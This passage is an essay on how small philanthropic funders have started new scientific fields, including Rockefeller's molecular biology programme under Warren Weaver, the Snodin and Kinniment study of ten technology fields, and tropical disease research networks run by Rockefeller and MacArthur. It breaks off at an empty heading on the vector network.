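# How small philanthropic funders start new scientific fields, and why some fields stall

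## What a scientific field is and when it has lasted

Field-building is the deliberate effort to turn a subject that few scientists study into a lasting area of academic research, with its own researchers, courses, jobs and grants. The federal government pays for most university research in the United States, but foundations and nonprofits have sometimes funded a subject years before any public agency took a steady interest. Private money has backed subjects including tropical disease research, synthetic biology (engineering living cells to do chosen tasks), cellular agriculture (growing meat and other animal products from cells), molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and law and economics. Some of these became ordinary parts of university life, but molecular nanotechnology, at least as its founders imagined it, did not. Explaining why requires a definition of a field and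 a way for an outsider to tell whether one has lasted.

### Fields, seed funders and stalls

A scientific field is a group of researchers who share problems and methods, train successors, and hold posts and grants that universities and funders award for that work. The posts and grants matter as much as the shared problems. Many scientists write an occasional paper on a subject that nobody would hire them to study, and research on that subject tends to end when they retire.

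A field is looser than a discipline. In an encyclopedia article on the term, Hammarfelt treats disciplines as matters of organisation, with their own degrees, textbooks, journals and job market. The article cites the sociologist Jerry Jacobs, who defines a discipline as a subject with degree-granting departments at a large number of universities. Physics meets this definition, but astronomy arguably doesn't, and few new subjects do. A specialty is much smaller than a discipline, and its members attend the same conferences and read one another's papers. In 1963, Derek de Solla Price estimated that a specialty has about 100 authors, and later estimates range from 250 to 600. If a new field begins as a specialty, its first funder needs to reach a few hundred people at most.

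A seed funder is a foundation or nonprofit that pays for early research in a subject before governments or industry do so regularly. A stall is a long period in which a subject gains no laboratories, posts or independent funders, or loses those it had.

Snodin and his co-author Megan Kinniment give a rough sense of how long a field takes to become self-sustaining, meaning that it can attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. They studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology, among them fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. Eight became self-sustaining, at a median of 18 years after someone first deliberately explored the technology. By that standard, a quiet decade does not mean a field has stalled. Genetic circuits took 5 years and lab-grown meat took 63. The other two fields were still not self-sustaining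 after 31 and 40 years.

These dates are rough, because Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly with Wikipedia and web searches, and the same person who recorded a field's history also judged when it had become self-sustaining. Their worked examples are more persuasive than the median. In 1993, for example, quantum computing was theoretical and funded from general physics money. Then Peter Shor published an algorithm showing that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used codes. By 1996 parts of the US government were organising workshops and calling for proposals, and physicists had built a first quantum logic gate. Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field was self-sustaining by then.

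A drop in the number of papers is weak evidence that a field has stalled, because mature fields shrink too. The 72 fields studied in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) rose and declined along much the same curve.

### How small is a small funder?

American universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year, according to federal statistics in NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal government supplied $64.7 billion (55 percent) and nonprofit organisations supplied $6.7 billion (5.7 percent). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most branches of science outside medicine, alone supplied $7.2 billion. A foundation that gives away $5 million a year gives less than a thousandth of that amount.

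So "small" describes the single funder, and only beside a government agency. Philanthropy taken together is large. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) added up private grants to American institutions involved in research and arrived at a total above the NSF's yearly awards and comparable to those of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. (That total covers grants to the institutions for any purpose, which is probably why it dwarfs the $6.7 billion.)

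A small funder can also be the largest one in its subject. The Clark Foundation began funding tropical disease research in 1974, and over the next 25 years its staff of three directed $90 million in grants, about $3.6 million a year, at three diseases. Philanthropy Roundtable's *New Urgency Against Tropical Diseases* reports that for most of these diseases Clark was the largest funder in the world, public or private. One of the conditions Snodin and Kinniment tracked in their study was "risk tolerant funding", money from backers who accept that the work may well fail, and they set the threshold for an entire field at $1 million a year in 1990 dollars. One modest foundation can meet that threshold alone, but the subject then depends on the decisions of a single board and is not yet a self-sustaining field.

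### A ladder of markers

Nobody can observe durability directly, so we have to look for markers, or visible signs that a field has lasted. Seven of them fall into a rough order. The early ones need only a seed funder and some willing scientists, while the later ones need people with no stake in the funder's plans to spend their own money or risk their own reputations.

| Marker | Who has to commit | Why it can mislead |
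|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | The seed funder and the scientists who attend | People will travel to a good meeting at someone else's expense |
| A course | A teacher, and usually a department or laboratory | It may end when the teacher leaves |
| A textbook or journal | Authors, editors and a publisher who expects readers | A journal can limp along on few good papers |
| Grants from a body that did not start the subject | Reviewers who owe the seed funder nothing | One sympathetic official may be behind all of them |
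| Permanent posts | A university, often for decades | A private gift may cover the salary |
| A dedicated review panel | A public agency that expects a steady flow of applications | Agencies merge and close panels |
| Students who now run laboratories | Hiring committees at several universities | The former students may have changed subject |

The early markers are weak evidence, though not trivial. In *Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines*, Chen and Yan (2025) followed two niche subjects in computer security through their annual conferences. The conference on cryptography in finance began in 1997, and the one on whether ordinary people can use security tools began in 2005. By 2023 they had published 651 and 402 main papers respectively, and both subjects had become mainstream. Chen and Yan chose these subjects partly because they had become mainstream, so the study doesn't show how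 many annual meetings dwindle and end.

One celebrated course is the summer class on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which the physicist-turned-biologist Max Delbrück first organised at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1945. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, credits it with helping to shape molecular biology. A required course is much stronger evidence of an established field than an optional one. According to figures that the philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, after the rise of bioethics, 84 percent did.

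New journals often appear soon after a new subject does. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) gives the examples of *Nanotechnology* and *AIDS*, which appeared after doctors identified the disease in the 1980s. Other researchers look for new fields in citation data, for instance by testing the claim in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) that separate communities merge as a field forms.

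Permanent posts rank high on the ladder because they let scientists train successors as part of their university jobs. Krishnan's *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (2009) lists six characteristics of a discipline, including its own object of study, theories and methods. It suggests that the most crucial may be an institutional form, meaning taught subjects, departments and professional associations. Without this, a discipline cannot continue from one generation to the next. Krishnan adds that new disciplines usually start with a professorial chair at an established university.

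A dedicated review panel matters because public agencies ask panels of scientists to judge applications. Without one, proposals go to specialists in neighbouring subjects, who may find them odd or unimportant. The last marker takes the longest to appear, because a doctoral student needs years of training and usually a temporary research post before running a laboratory. A funder who starts with students may wait a decade or more to see it.

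Press coverage is a weaker sign than any of the seven. Lab-grown meat had plenty by 2010. A published plan for large-scale production had drawn wide media attention five years earlier, and *Time* had named cultured meat one of the 50 breakthrough ideas of 2009. Yet the Dutch government, a major funder for years, had just cut its support, and Snodin and Kinniment think the field could still have faded. They find its position by 2013 more reassuring, citing a count of 30 laboratories at work in 2012, new companies and a televised tasting of a lab-grown hamburger. In the ten fields they studied, neither public awareness nor an idea that easily captures the imagination seemed necessary for a field to establish itself. Early publicity may even do harm. Muehlhauser thinks it plausible that popular outreach ahead of technical work helped to turn neighbouring scientists against nanotechnology and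 cryonics (freezing the dead in hope of reviving them).

Companies are weak evidence of a field, though better than headlines because investors have put money into them. Investors are betting on a product, and a start-up can keep its results secret, has little reason to train students, and may take its whole staff out of the subject when it closes. A single striking paper is also weak evidence, because it may show only what one group can do. Shor's algorithm was very consequential, but even then quantum computing became a field through the work other people did next.

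### Why some scientific movements succeed

Markers show that a field has lasted, but they don't explain how it came to last. The best-known general explanation is *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), which borrows from research on social movements such as civil rights campaigns. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Such a movement is temporary, and it is political in the narrow sense that its success would shift posts, money and attention from some people to others.

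Frickel and Gross propose four conditions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scientists are unhappy with the main direction of their subject. Breaking with colleagues is risky, and eminent people can best afford the risk.
2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get hold of resources: jobs, research money, places to publish, prestige. Sooner or later some of them need secure academic posts.
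3. It does better the more access it has to places where members can meet possible recruits repeatedly, such as laboratories, conferences, research retreats and graduate programmes.
4. It depends on members presenting their ideas in terms that speak to the existing concerns of the scientists they hope to win over.

A funder can pay for much of the second and third conditions, but the first and fourth are harder to buy. Money can help a professor act on a grievance but can't easily create one, and receiving a grant doesn't make anyone better at explaining a strange new subject to sceptical chemists.

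The theory draws on case studies, including some failures, and its propositions were offered as a starting point. A blog post on the article, Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), objects to the phrase "general theory", describing the article as a set of generalisations about helpful conditions, with little on how particular institutions and networks produced particular outcomes. Frickel conceded part of this when Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, asked him what research should come next. He said that case studies alone could not settle the larger questions, and that he had not yet worked out how to collect comparable data on many movements over long periods. Sociologists still teach the article, which appears on the University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026).

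Resources and recruits also flow to movements that are already winning, so the second and third conditions may be results of success as well as causes. The theory also assumes resistance, but many subjects that attract seed funders face indifference instead, and a subject that everyone ignores may need different help from one that respected scientists oppose. Still, the theory corrects the common assumption that good ideas spread on their merits. Frickel argues that new ideas are necessary, but that someone also has to organise support for them.

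### The funder's usual tools

That support can be organised in several familiar ways. Workshops and conferences bring scattered researchers together for a few days. A fellowship pays one person to work on the subject, often for a year or more, and a course introduces students to it. A chair is a professorship tied to the subject, and a centre gives several researchers a shared base and some staff. In a call for proposals, the funder describes a problem and invites scientists to compete for money to work on it.

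In a 2017 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser examined how well such tools had worked. His two main findings were that funders have tried most of the obvious methods, which often work, and that fields grew in very different ways. Some fields relied on a few rich donors, and others on many small donors, governments or companies. Some funders actively steered their subject, while others mostly waited for applications. Deliberate field-building explains much of the growth in some cases, but in others outside events, such as a change in geopolitics, explain more.

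The way Muehlhauser picked his cases limits what "often" can mean. He favoured fields that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as his organisation saw it in mid-2016. That research was then very young, and the organisation expected to apply the lessons there first. He also favoured fields with accessible and helpful histories. People write more histories of fields that succeeded, so his sample probably includes too few failures. Snodin and Kinniment likewise found it hard to identify fields that made some progress but never became established. Muehlhauser looked fairly thoroughly only at bioethics, and he describes his other write-ups as quicker and more impressionistic. This evidence can't be used to calculate a success rate for workshops or chairs.

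Muehlhauser concludes that the early funders of bioethics did most of the obvious things and then "got lucky" in how much those things achieved, because doctors had largely left medical ethics unattended. The same workshops and centres might have achieved far less in a subject that another profession guarded, so even this thorough case leaves some doubt about how well these methods work.

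## Choosing a subject that is ready to grow

The early funders of bioethics were lucky partly because of the subject they had picked, and a funder has more control over its subject than over most of what follows. A grant in a subject that is ready to grow draws in researchers who go on to win money elsewhere, but the same grant in a subject that isn't ready keeps a few enthusiasts going until the money runs out.

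Three tests help to tell these situations apart. Does another field already have methods that would work on the subject's problems? Do several capable researchers want to move into the subject? Could they get results within a single grant, so that they have something to show the next funder? These rules of thumb come mostly from one famous programme, whose director judged subjects in roughly this way.

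### Borrowing from physics and chemistry

Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. The following year he began a programme in what he later named molecular biology, the study of life through the molecules inside living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the programme's main idea was to apply the better-developed tools of physics and chemistry to unanswered questions in the life sciences.

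Rockefeller was a very large funder for its day. The historian Robert Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* (1976) that the big private foundations were the main patrons of American academic science before the Second World War, because government and industry mostly ran their own research. The Rockefeller boards put $45 million into the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, but even they had become too small to steer American universities as a whole. In a 1927 letter that Kohler quotes in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, Raymond Fosdick, later the Foundation's president, called its funds "relatively insignificant" beside what universities were spending. The Foundation responded by concentrating its money.

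Weaver's first proposal was broader, and also covered earth science, psychology and the theory of probability. The Foundation's president cut most of this, and the trustees soon ended the little earth science that remained. Kohler thinks the shortage of money during the Depression helped, because it removed distractions and left a programme with a single theme. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026), an admiring essay on Weaver, estimates that about 80 percent of the division's budget went to molecular biology for some two decades.

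Biologists had long talked of using physics and chemistry, and they knew how hard it was in practice. But by the 1930s they could borrow new techniques. Chemists could use isotopes, variant forms of an element, to follow a substance through the body. The ultracentrifuge separated large molecules by spinning them at very high speed, and X-ray crystallography revealed how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Rockefeller had itself spent more than a decade building up physics and chemistry in universities. A small funder can't do that, so it has to look for methods that somebody else has already paid for.

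By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects, 16 in biochemistry and biophysics. A typical project grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, or roughly $160,000 a year in today's money. The division budgeted $185,000 for its first five grants, so some were much larger. Many grants paid physical scientists and biologists to work together. One group at Columbia University, for example, used heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) in biological experiments.

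David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, predicted in 1934 that knowledge would build up slowly and become profoundly important only after a few decades. He was about right, since James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. In the meantime, Weaver could show his trustees progress, because applying a new instrument to an old biological problem was almost certain to produce something new.

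Weaver also held back from some subjects. According to Kohler, the ideal subject for the Foundation had some past success and obvious room for more. It did not need a large sum before showing results, and it was not already so well funded that extra money would add little. Weaver applied this standard to several subjects in his reports and memoranda from 1936 to 1938.

| Subject | Weaver's assessment | What he did |
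|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | An established discipline with the best openings for new physical techniques | Put most of his molecular biology projects here |
| Experimental embryology | Small and healthy, but chemical and X-ray studies of embryos were some way off | Let it stay small |
| Nutrition | Growing fast, with ample money from government and drug companies | Paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins |
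| Biophysics | An "orphan subject" with few departments or permanent jobs | Backed individual projects but did not try to build the field |

Biophysics shows why a funder should ask whether a subject offers careers as well as whether researchers are enthusiastic. Weaver noted that able young physicists were interested but hesitated to enter a profession with so little chance of a permanent job. Creating those jobs would have required endowing professorships, building laboratories and training recruits, which even the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. Weaver recommended the subject to funders with faith and patience.

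It is also best to gauge interest before announcing any money. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, complained in 1934 that a planned programme would tempt scientists into subjects for the sake of the grants. Fosdick, who supported Weaver, admitted that if a foundation declared an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. A large number of applications is therefore poor evidence that researchers want to move into a subject. Better evidence is that some have already started working on it in their spare time or with money meant for something else.

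### Did Weaver change biology?

Between 1954 and 1965, 18 scientists won Nobel Prizes for work in molecular biology, and 15 of them had received Rockefeller money. According to *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, a longer piece by the same admirer, Weaver calculated that the funding came an average of more than nineteen years before the prize.

This record is impressive, but it can't show how much difference Weaver made. The count leaves out everyone he funded who won nothing. Rockefeller was also such a dominant patron that many of the leading researchers would probably have received its money under any sensible director. The long gap suggests that the Foundation was finding people early, although some of it is the usual delay between a discovery and a prize. Weaver also did not find all the winners himself. Linus Pauling, who won the chemistry prize in 1954, had a Rockefeller grant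 by 1930, two years before Weaver arrived.

Donors tend to give the Rockefeller Foundation most of the credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* describes it as "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". Historians are more divided, though Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, also gives sponsors a large role. She argues that molecular biology grew through systematic efforts by leading scientists and their funders to direct biology towards a shared vision of science and society.

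In 1982, Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual view of the Rockefeller Foundation's role in molecular biology. García Deister (2011) describes her argument and the controversy that followed in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Abir-Am accepts that the Foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences. She argues that it picked its scientists well and paid them to apply physicists' tools to biology, but did little directly to create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. Four historians published replies. One of them, Edward Yoxen, saw a more ambitious programme, in which the Foundation selected problems and methods in order to change what counted as an explanation in biology.

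Kohler's position is somewhere between these. In 1976 he concluded that Weaver had changed the direction of several disciplines, above all biochemistry, where a new generation learned to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. By 1991 he was arguing that Weaver's main concern had been to help individuals who worked across disciplines, rather than to solve particular problems. Barany (2018) reports in *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* that a 1946 booklet for Rockefeller officers emphasised applicants' personal connections and future potential, which is consistent with Kohler's later view. Well-connected, promising applicants would also have been the most likely to succeed with money from another funder.

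The dispute is partly about what "molecular biology" means. In a letter to Crick, Weaver (1965) objected to a rival account that credited the field's rise to money from polio and cancer research. He defined molecular biology broadly, as the use of physical scientists' techniques on basic biological problems at the molecular level, and thought it was recognisable by the mid-1930s. One of the scientists he disagreed with saw it as mainly the study of the molecular basis of heredity. Rockefeller funded the field from the beginning by Weaver's definition, but by the narrower one much of the decisive work came after the war, when public money was beginning to arrive.

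The safest conclusion is that Weaver brought physical methods into biology sooner than they would otherwise have arrived. He claimed little more himself in 1936, when he admitted that a considerable part of the funding had added to the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature or quality, but believed that some lines of work would not have happened without it.

A subject that passes the readiness tests, with proven methods, willing recruits and quick results, is also the kind most likely to grow without help. So a funder needs to know why nobody else is paying for it. The work Weaver funded probably lacked other support because it fell between disciplines. Few of his grants in biochemistry and biophysics went to conventional biochemists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from the recipients. He thought outsiders were doing the most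 promising work, and they had no obvious place to apply for funding.

### Twenty years with the wrong tools

DNA nanotechnology was much slower to take off. Researchers in this field use DNA as a building material, relying on the predictable way its strands stick together. Ned Seeman founded the field with a 1982 paper that proposed making lattices out of DNA. According to Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, he then worked nearly alone for about twenty years, gradually working out experimental techniques and basic structures. His results were impressive but had no practical use. In the 2000s, the tools for making and examining DNA structures became good enough for more exciting work, such as DNA "walkers", tiny structures that move along a track, and DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into a chosen shape. Many new groups then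 joined the field.

A funder who met Seeman in 1985 would have found one very capable person with inadequate tools. Paying five more laboratories to join him would probably have achieved little. Supporting Seeman alone would have been better, but the funder would have had to accept keeping the subject alive for perhaps fifteen years, with no assurance that the tools would improve. That can be a good use of a small budget, because one laboratory is cheap, but it is a mistake if the funder has promised its board a growing field.

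RNA vaccines show the risk of applying the tests too strictly. The research started well in the early 1990s, then stalled because delivering RNA into animals had deadly side effects. Many people decided it wasn't worth funding. Two scientists worked on the safety problem for about a decade and found a way around it by 2005, and companies then became interested. In the late 1990s this subject would have failed at least two of the tests, since few people wanted to join and results were years away. But it had a well-defined obstacle and two people determined to remove it, which is about as much as a small funder can hope for in a subject that isn't ready. Funders can also misjudge how far off a solution is, as the Clark Foundation did when it made a vaccine its goal before the science was ready.

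### What ten technology fields have in common

Seeman's field is one of the ten that Snodin and Kinniment dated. They also listed 29 factors that might help a field grow, such as a prestigious advocate, an early prototype, or regular contact among at least five researchers. For each field, they marked every factor as on or off in each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, and looked at which factors had changed before the field became self-sustaining.

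Fields with fewer than 13 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining the following year, while fields with more than 20 had a good chance. The factors that tended to appear in the preceding 20 years were mostly concrete: practical designs, prototypes, a network of researchers, funding that allowed for failure, and often an important paper. Advances in fabrication often came even earlier, roughly 10 to 25 years ahead in five of the eight successful fields. This fits the idea that a funder should check the tools first.

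All eight successful fields had prototypes by the time they became self-sustaining, and none was facing pushback from mainstream scientists at that point. The two unsuccessful fields, atomically precise manufacturing (the goal of molecular nanotechnology) and a programme to reverse the damage of ageing, had no prototypes and did face pushback. Snodin treats this as a weak hint, because he and Kinniment may have picked unusually ambitious examples of failure.

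Risk-tolerant funding may well be necessary for a field to succeed, but it clearly isn't enough. All eight successful fields had such funding above the study's threshold before they became self-sustaining, in some cases for more than ten years, but the two unsuccessful fields had also had it for a decade or more. Whether the funding came before or after practical progress varied from field to field.

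All of this depends on the study's rough dates. A field's origin year is when deliberate work on it began, which can be long after someone first had the idea. Snodin and Kinniment put the origin of lab-grown meat around 1950 because they believe Willem van Eelen began working on it in that decade. A later start date would shorten the 63-year wait considerably.

The year a field became established is harder to pin down. For artificial intelligence, Kinniment chose 1956, when many of the researchers first met at a workshop at Dartmouth College. For fusion power she chose 1955, partly because it fell about halfway between the first false reports of success and the full declassification of the research. Snodin chose 2001 for DNA nanotechnology, since a few groups were active by then and the US government had just launched a large nanotechnology initiative. But DNA origami, one of the breakthroughs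 credited with bringing in new groups, was first described in a 2006 paper, five years after the field was supposedly secure.

Snodin and Kinniment had hoped to use a more objective measure, such as counts of papers or patents, but found none that worked. Snodin also worried that they had unconsciously favoured establishment years in which several factors began together, and one of his checks gave some support to this. But when he shifted the establishment years at random by a few years, the link between the number of factors and establishment held up fairly well. The broad pattern is probably sound, but eight successes are too few to show which factors matter most, or whether any of them cause growth.

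Citation data can give a more objective, shorter-term forecast. *Self-Sustaining Fields Literature Review* (Kinniment, 2021) reports that simple measures, such as changes in the average age of the references in a topic's papers, can predict somewhat accurately which areas will grow rapidly within three years. These measures are of limited use to a seed funder, because a subject with only one or two laboratories has very few papers to measure.

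## Bringing established laboratories into a neglected subject

A subject with only one or two laboratories needs more of them, but a new laboratory takes years to staff and equip. Persuading existing laboratories to take up the subject is quicker, since they already have trained people, equipment and a reputation. But their directors usually have good reasons to refuse. They have grants, students and half-finished projects in another specialty, and they would start as beginners in the new one.

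In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to overcome this reluctance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers studied how scientists responded to these invitations and found that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of money. But the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

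A small funder can't outbid the NIH, so it has to make it easier for established laboratories to move into a neglected subject. Two American foundations tried to do this in tropical disease research with network grants, in which a single programme funds several laboratories on condition that they meet, share results and plan together. The Rockefeller Foundation ran its Great Neglected Diseases of Mankind programme from 1978 to 1988, and the MacArthur Foundation ran its Vector Biology Network from 1990 to 2000. The MacArthur network grew out of advice from the Rockefeller programme's director.

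### Warren's offer

Kenneth Warren was a physician at Case Western Reserve University who studied schistosomiasis, a disease people catch from parasitic worms in fresh water. In 1977 he became director of health sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation. He thought that immunologists and molecular biologists had largely neglected the parasites that infect hundreds of millions of people in poor countries.

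According to *The history of the neglected tropical disease movement*, Warren hoped that the phrase "great neglected diseases" in the programme's name would attract scientists who worked on model organisms, the easily studied species that biologists use to investigate general questions. He pointed out that schistosomiasis caused liver disease in 100 million people, while the world spent less than $5 million on research into it.

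The Rockefeller Foundation's trustees approved the programme in December 1977, and the foundation's *Annual Report 1978* (1978) reprints their resolution. They planned for up to 12 research units, each receiving about $150,000 a year (roughly $750,000 in today's money) for at most eight years, and initially provided $600,000. If all 12 units had run for the full term at that rate, the programme would have cost $14.4 million, or $1.8 million a year. Most of the money was for young researchers' salaries and for travel to partner centres in developing countries.

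The Foundation had already tried the idea in 1974, when it gave $525,000 for a unit of the same kind at Case Western. Gerald Keusch, who later led the unit at Tufts University, told Panosian Dunavan and Rosenthal (*The Way We Were*, 2017) that Warren had perfected his approach at Case Western before expanding it.

By the end of 1978 the network had ten units: five in tropical or geographic medicine, three in immunology and two in pharmacology. The hosts included Harvard, Oxford, the Weizmann Institute in Israel and the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute in Melbourne. Oxford's first grant was only $30,000, while a pharmacology group at Case Western received $150,000.

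Most of these groups could start with what they already knew. Oxford's unit, under David Weatherall, worked on inherited blood disorders and their relationship to malaria. The immunologists in Melbourne set out to isolate molecules from parasites for use in diagnostic tests, and the pharmacologists at Case Western studied how parasites and their hosts process drugs. If even small changes of direction are expensive, it makes sense for a funder to ask for the smallest change needed. The grants also let a director add a few young researchers without abandoning the laboratory's existing work.

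The terms were unusually generous. In his *Reminiscences*, Weatherall recalls that the invitation surprised him, and that he accepted when he heard it offered at least eight years of support and required only a yearly meeting with the other groups, though the trustees had set eight years as the maximum. A director who fears running out of money in a new subject after a three-year grant may well accept an offer of eight years. Julia Walsh, who worked with Warren on health policy, considers his commitment to long-term funding a key to the programme's success.

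### One compulsory meeting

The first annual meeting took place in November 1978 at Rockefeller University in New York. Over six days the groups reported early findings, including one on how sickle-cell disease protects people against malaria. Members and 300 guests then took a four-day course in tropical medicine. Many of the members presumably knew far more about cells and molecules than about the diseases they had agreed to study.

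The meeting was also a cheap way to check on the grants. The Foundation's officers planned to visit each unit and read its publications, but they also expected the researchers to judge one another's work at the meeting. A staff of a few people can't assess immunology, pharmacology and epidemiology equally well, but the network had specialists in all three.

Members seem to have enjoyed belonging to the programme. Keith McAdam, who joined the Tufts unit, says in *Kenneth Warren and the Great Neglected Diseases of Mankind Programme* (Keating, 2017) that the compulsory meeting helped people identify with parasitology, with Warren and with the Foundation. The meeting also brought in recruits, including Carlos Gitler of the Weizmann Institute, who decided to move his research to parasites after attending the first one.

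The best-known result of the 1978 meeting came from a private conversation. Peter Williams, director of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, attended as an observer. On the first evening he invited Weatherall to his room for Scotch, and they discussed how British universities could form partnerships with medical centres in the tropics. In 1979 Oxford, the Wellcome Trust and Mahidol University opened a research unit in Bangkok. Weatherall had expected it to last about six months, but it flourished, and he believes its success led to Oxford's other units in Vietnam and Kenya.

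David Warrell, the Bangkok unit's first director, dates its origins earlier. In the same booklet as Weatherall, he says he approached the Wellcome Trust in December 1977 about working in the Far East. In May 1978, six months before the New York meeting, he toured possible sites in Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. He also says he needed Weatherall and Williams, his "big guns", to secure a long-term agreement. So the unit probably originated before the New York meeting, rather than at it as Weatherall suggests, though the meeting may have won over the two people whose support Warrell needed.

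Warren also wanted a course for newcomers, and the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, agreed to host it. In February 1979 the laboratory's director wrote to him that its trustees had approved the proposal without dissent (Gross, 1979). The course, Biology of Parasitism, was still running in 2017, almost thirty years after Warren's programme ended. The choice of host probably helped it last, since the trustees had committed to the course as part of their own long-term plan.

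The Rockefeller Foundation reports that 360 trained scientists had collaborated in 26 countries by the end of the programme. This figure is a fair measure of the programme's reach, but it doesn't separate scientists the network trained from those already working on these diseases.

The programme did less to reassure students about their career prospects. Peter Hotez studied hookworm as a doctoral student at Rockefeller University and later joined the junior faculty at Yale. In *Tropical Diseases Research*, Hotez (2008) recalls that people told him several times during those two decades that he was unlikely to make a career of neglected tropical diseases. Only a few organisations offered long-term support, and the sums were modest by later standards.

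### Warren's fall and what survived it

The Rockefeller Foundation ended the programme in 1987 or 1988 (accounts differ), and Warren left after 11 years there. Walsh told Panosian Dunavan and Rosenthal that the story in Keating's book was an excellent example of "donor fatigue", in which the president and board simply wanted to fund something different.

The Rockefeller Foundation's official explanation of its new direction was more principled. In its *President's Review & Annual Report 1987*, the outgoing president, Richard Lyman, described a new approach to development, approved by the trustees in 1986, that gave more weight to the needs and abilities of developing countries and less to technology alone. Lyman also admitted that the urge to do something new was "endemic in the big foundations". Warren's manner can't have helped him. Keating portrays a charming but combative man who easily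 made powerful enemies, and Walsh remembers him interrupting the heads of agencies at meetings.

In *The Impact of Ken Warren's Leadership*, the NIH malaria researcher Louis Miller (2017) objects that Keating leaves the impression that Warren's legacy ended when he left the Foundation. Miller follows the people who came to the 1978 meeting. In Melbourne, Gus Nossal recruited the molecular biologist David Kemp to work on malaria, and then two of Kemp's students. One of them, Alan Cowman, later led a large malaria group of his own. In Sweden, a student of Hans Wigzell and Peter Perlmann now leads malaria research at the Karolinska Institute. Weatherall's circle at Oxford included the heads of research programmes in Kenya and Thailand.

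Students now run laboratories in several countries, which is the last marker on the ladder. Miller suspects the meeting influenced Oxford a great deal, but he accepts that nobody will ever know how much. He is also a little unfair to Keating, whose book continues with a chapter called "Warren in Retrospect" and whose introduction credits the programme with bringing "a stellar cohort" into parasitology.

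All these witnesses were friendly to the programme. Anthony Cerami headed one of the ten original units, and a foundation named after him helped pay for Keating's biography, for which Weatherall wrote the foreword. Miller later led a laboratory in the MacArthur network. Their accounts describe many scientists who stayed with tropical diseases but rarely mention anyone who took Warren's money and then returned to an old specialty, so it is hard to say how often the network permanently changed a laboratory's direction.

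### From parasites to the insects that carry them

Warren's approach also continued at the MacArthur Foundation. Jonas Salk, who developed the first successful polio vaccine, joined its board in the early 1980s and asked health experts where a new foundation could be most useful. Warren told him that the time was right for a major effort to understand parasitic diseases at the molecular level. According to Beaty, Prager and colleagues (2009) in *From Tucson to Genomics and Transgenics*, Salk then persuaded the rest of the board.

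In 1984 MacArthur started a consortium of laboratories at eleven institutions to study the molecular biology of parasites. It also supported workshops, equipment and a summer course at Woods Hole. Four of the institutions (Case Western, Harvard, the Weizmann Institute and the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute) had hosted Rockefeller units since 1978, so Warren had already done some of the work of persuading scientists there to study parasites. The MacArthur Foundation's *Consortium on the Biology of Parasitic Diseases* credits the programme with making the subject respectable and helping to attract much more money from the NIH.

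The consortium led MacArthur to a second neglected subject, the insects that transmit malaria and several other parasitic diseases to people. Biologists call these insects vectors. Scientists tended to treat mosquitoes as little more than "flying syringes", as the MacArthur Foundation puts it. Few laboratory scientists studied vectors, partly because insect biologists preferred fruit flies and large moths to mosquitoes, which are small and awkward to keep. American universities also separated potential collaborators, putting medical entomologists in schools of agriculture and parasitologists in schools of medicine. And many people assumed that better drugs and vaccines were on the way.

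In 1985 the MacArthur Foundation invited six scientists to a one-day meeting with its programme officer, Denis Prager. They agreed that the time was right for a serious research effort, but the foundation did not start one immediately. Over the next few years several opportunities arose. Fotis Kafatos, an insect biologist with laboratories at Harvard and in Crete, agreed to devote half his laboratory to vectors. Anthony James had a chance to start a vector laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. Colorado State University created a laboratory for insect-borne diseases, and the National Science Foundation was already funding a centre for insect science at the University of Arizona.

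MacArthur lost almost nothing by waiting, and by the time the network began, other institutions had paid for much of the space and equipment. The subject would have passed the readiness tests fairly comfortably by 1989. Fruit-fly genetics had supplied the methods, several good people wanted to move into it, and early molecular tools had already helped researchers detect insecticide resistance and tell apart mosquito species that look identical.

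### How the vector network worked

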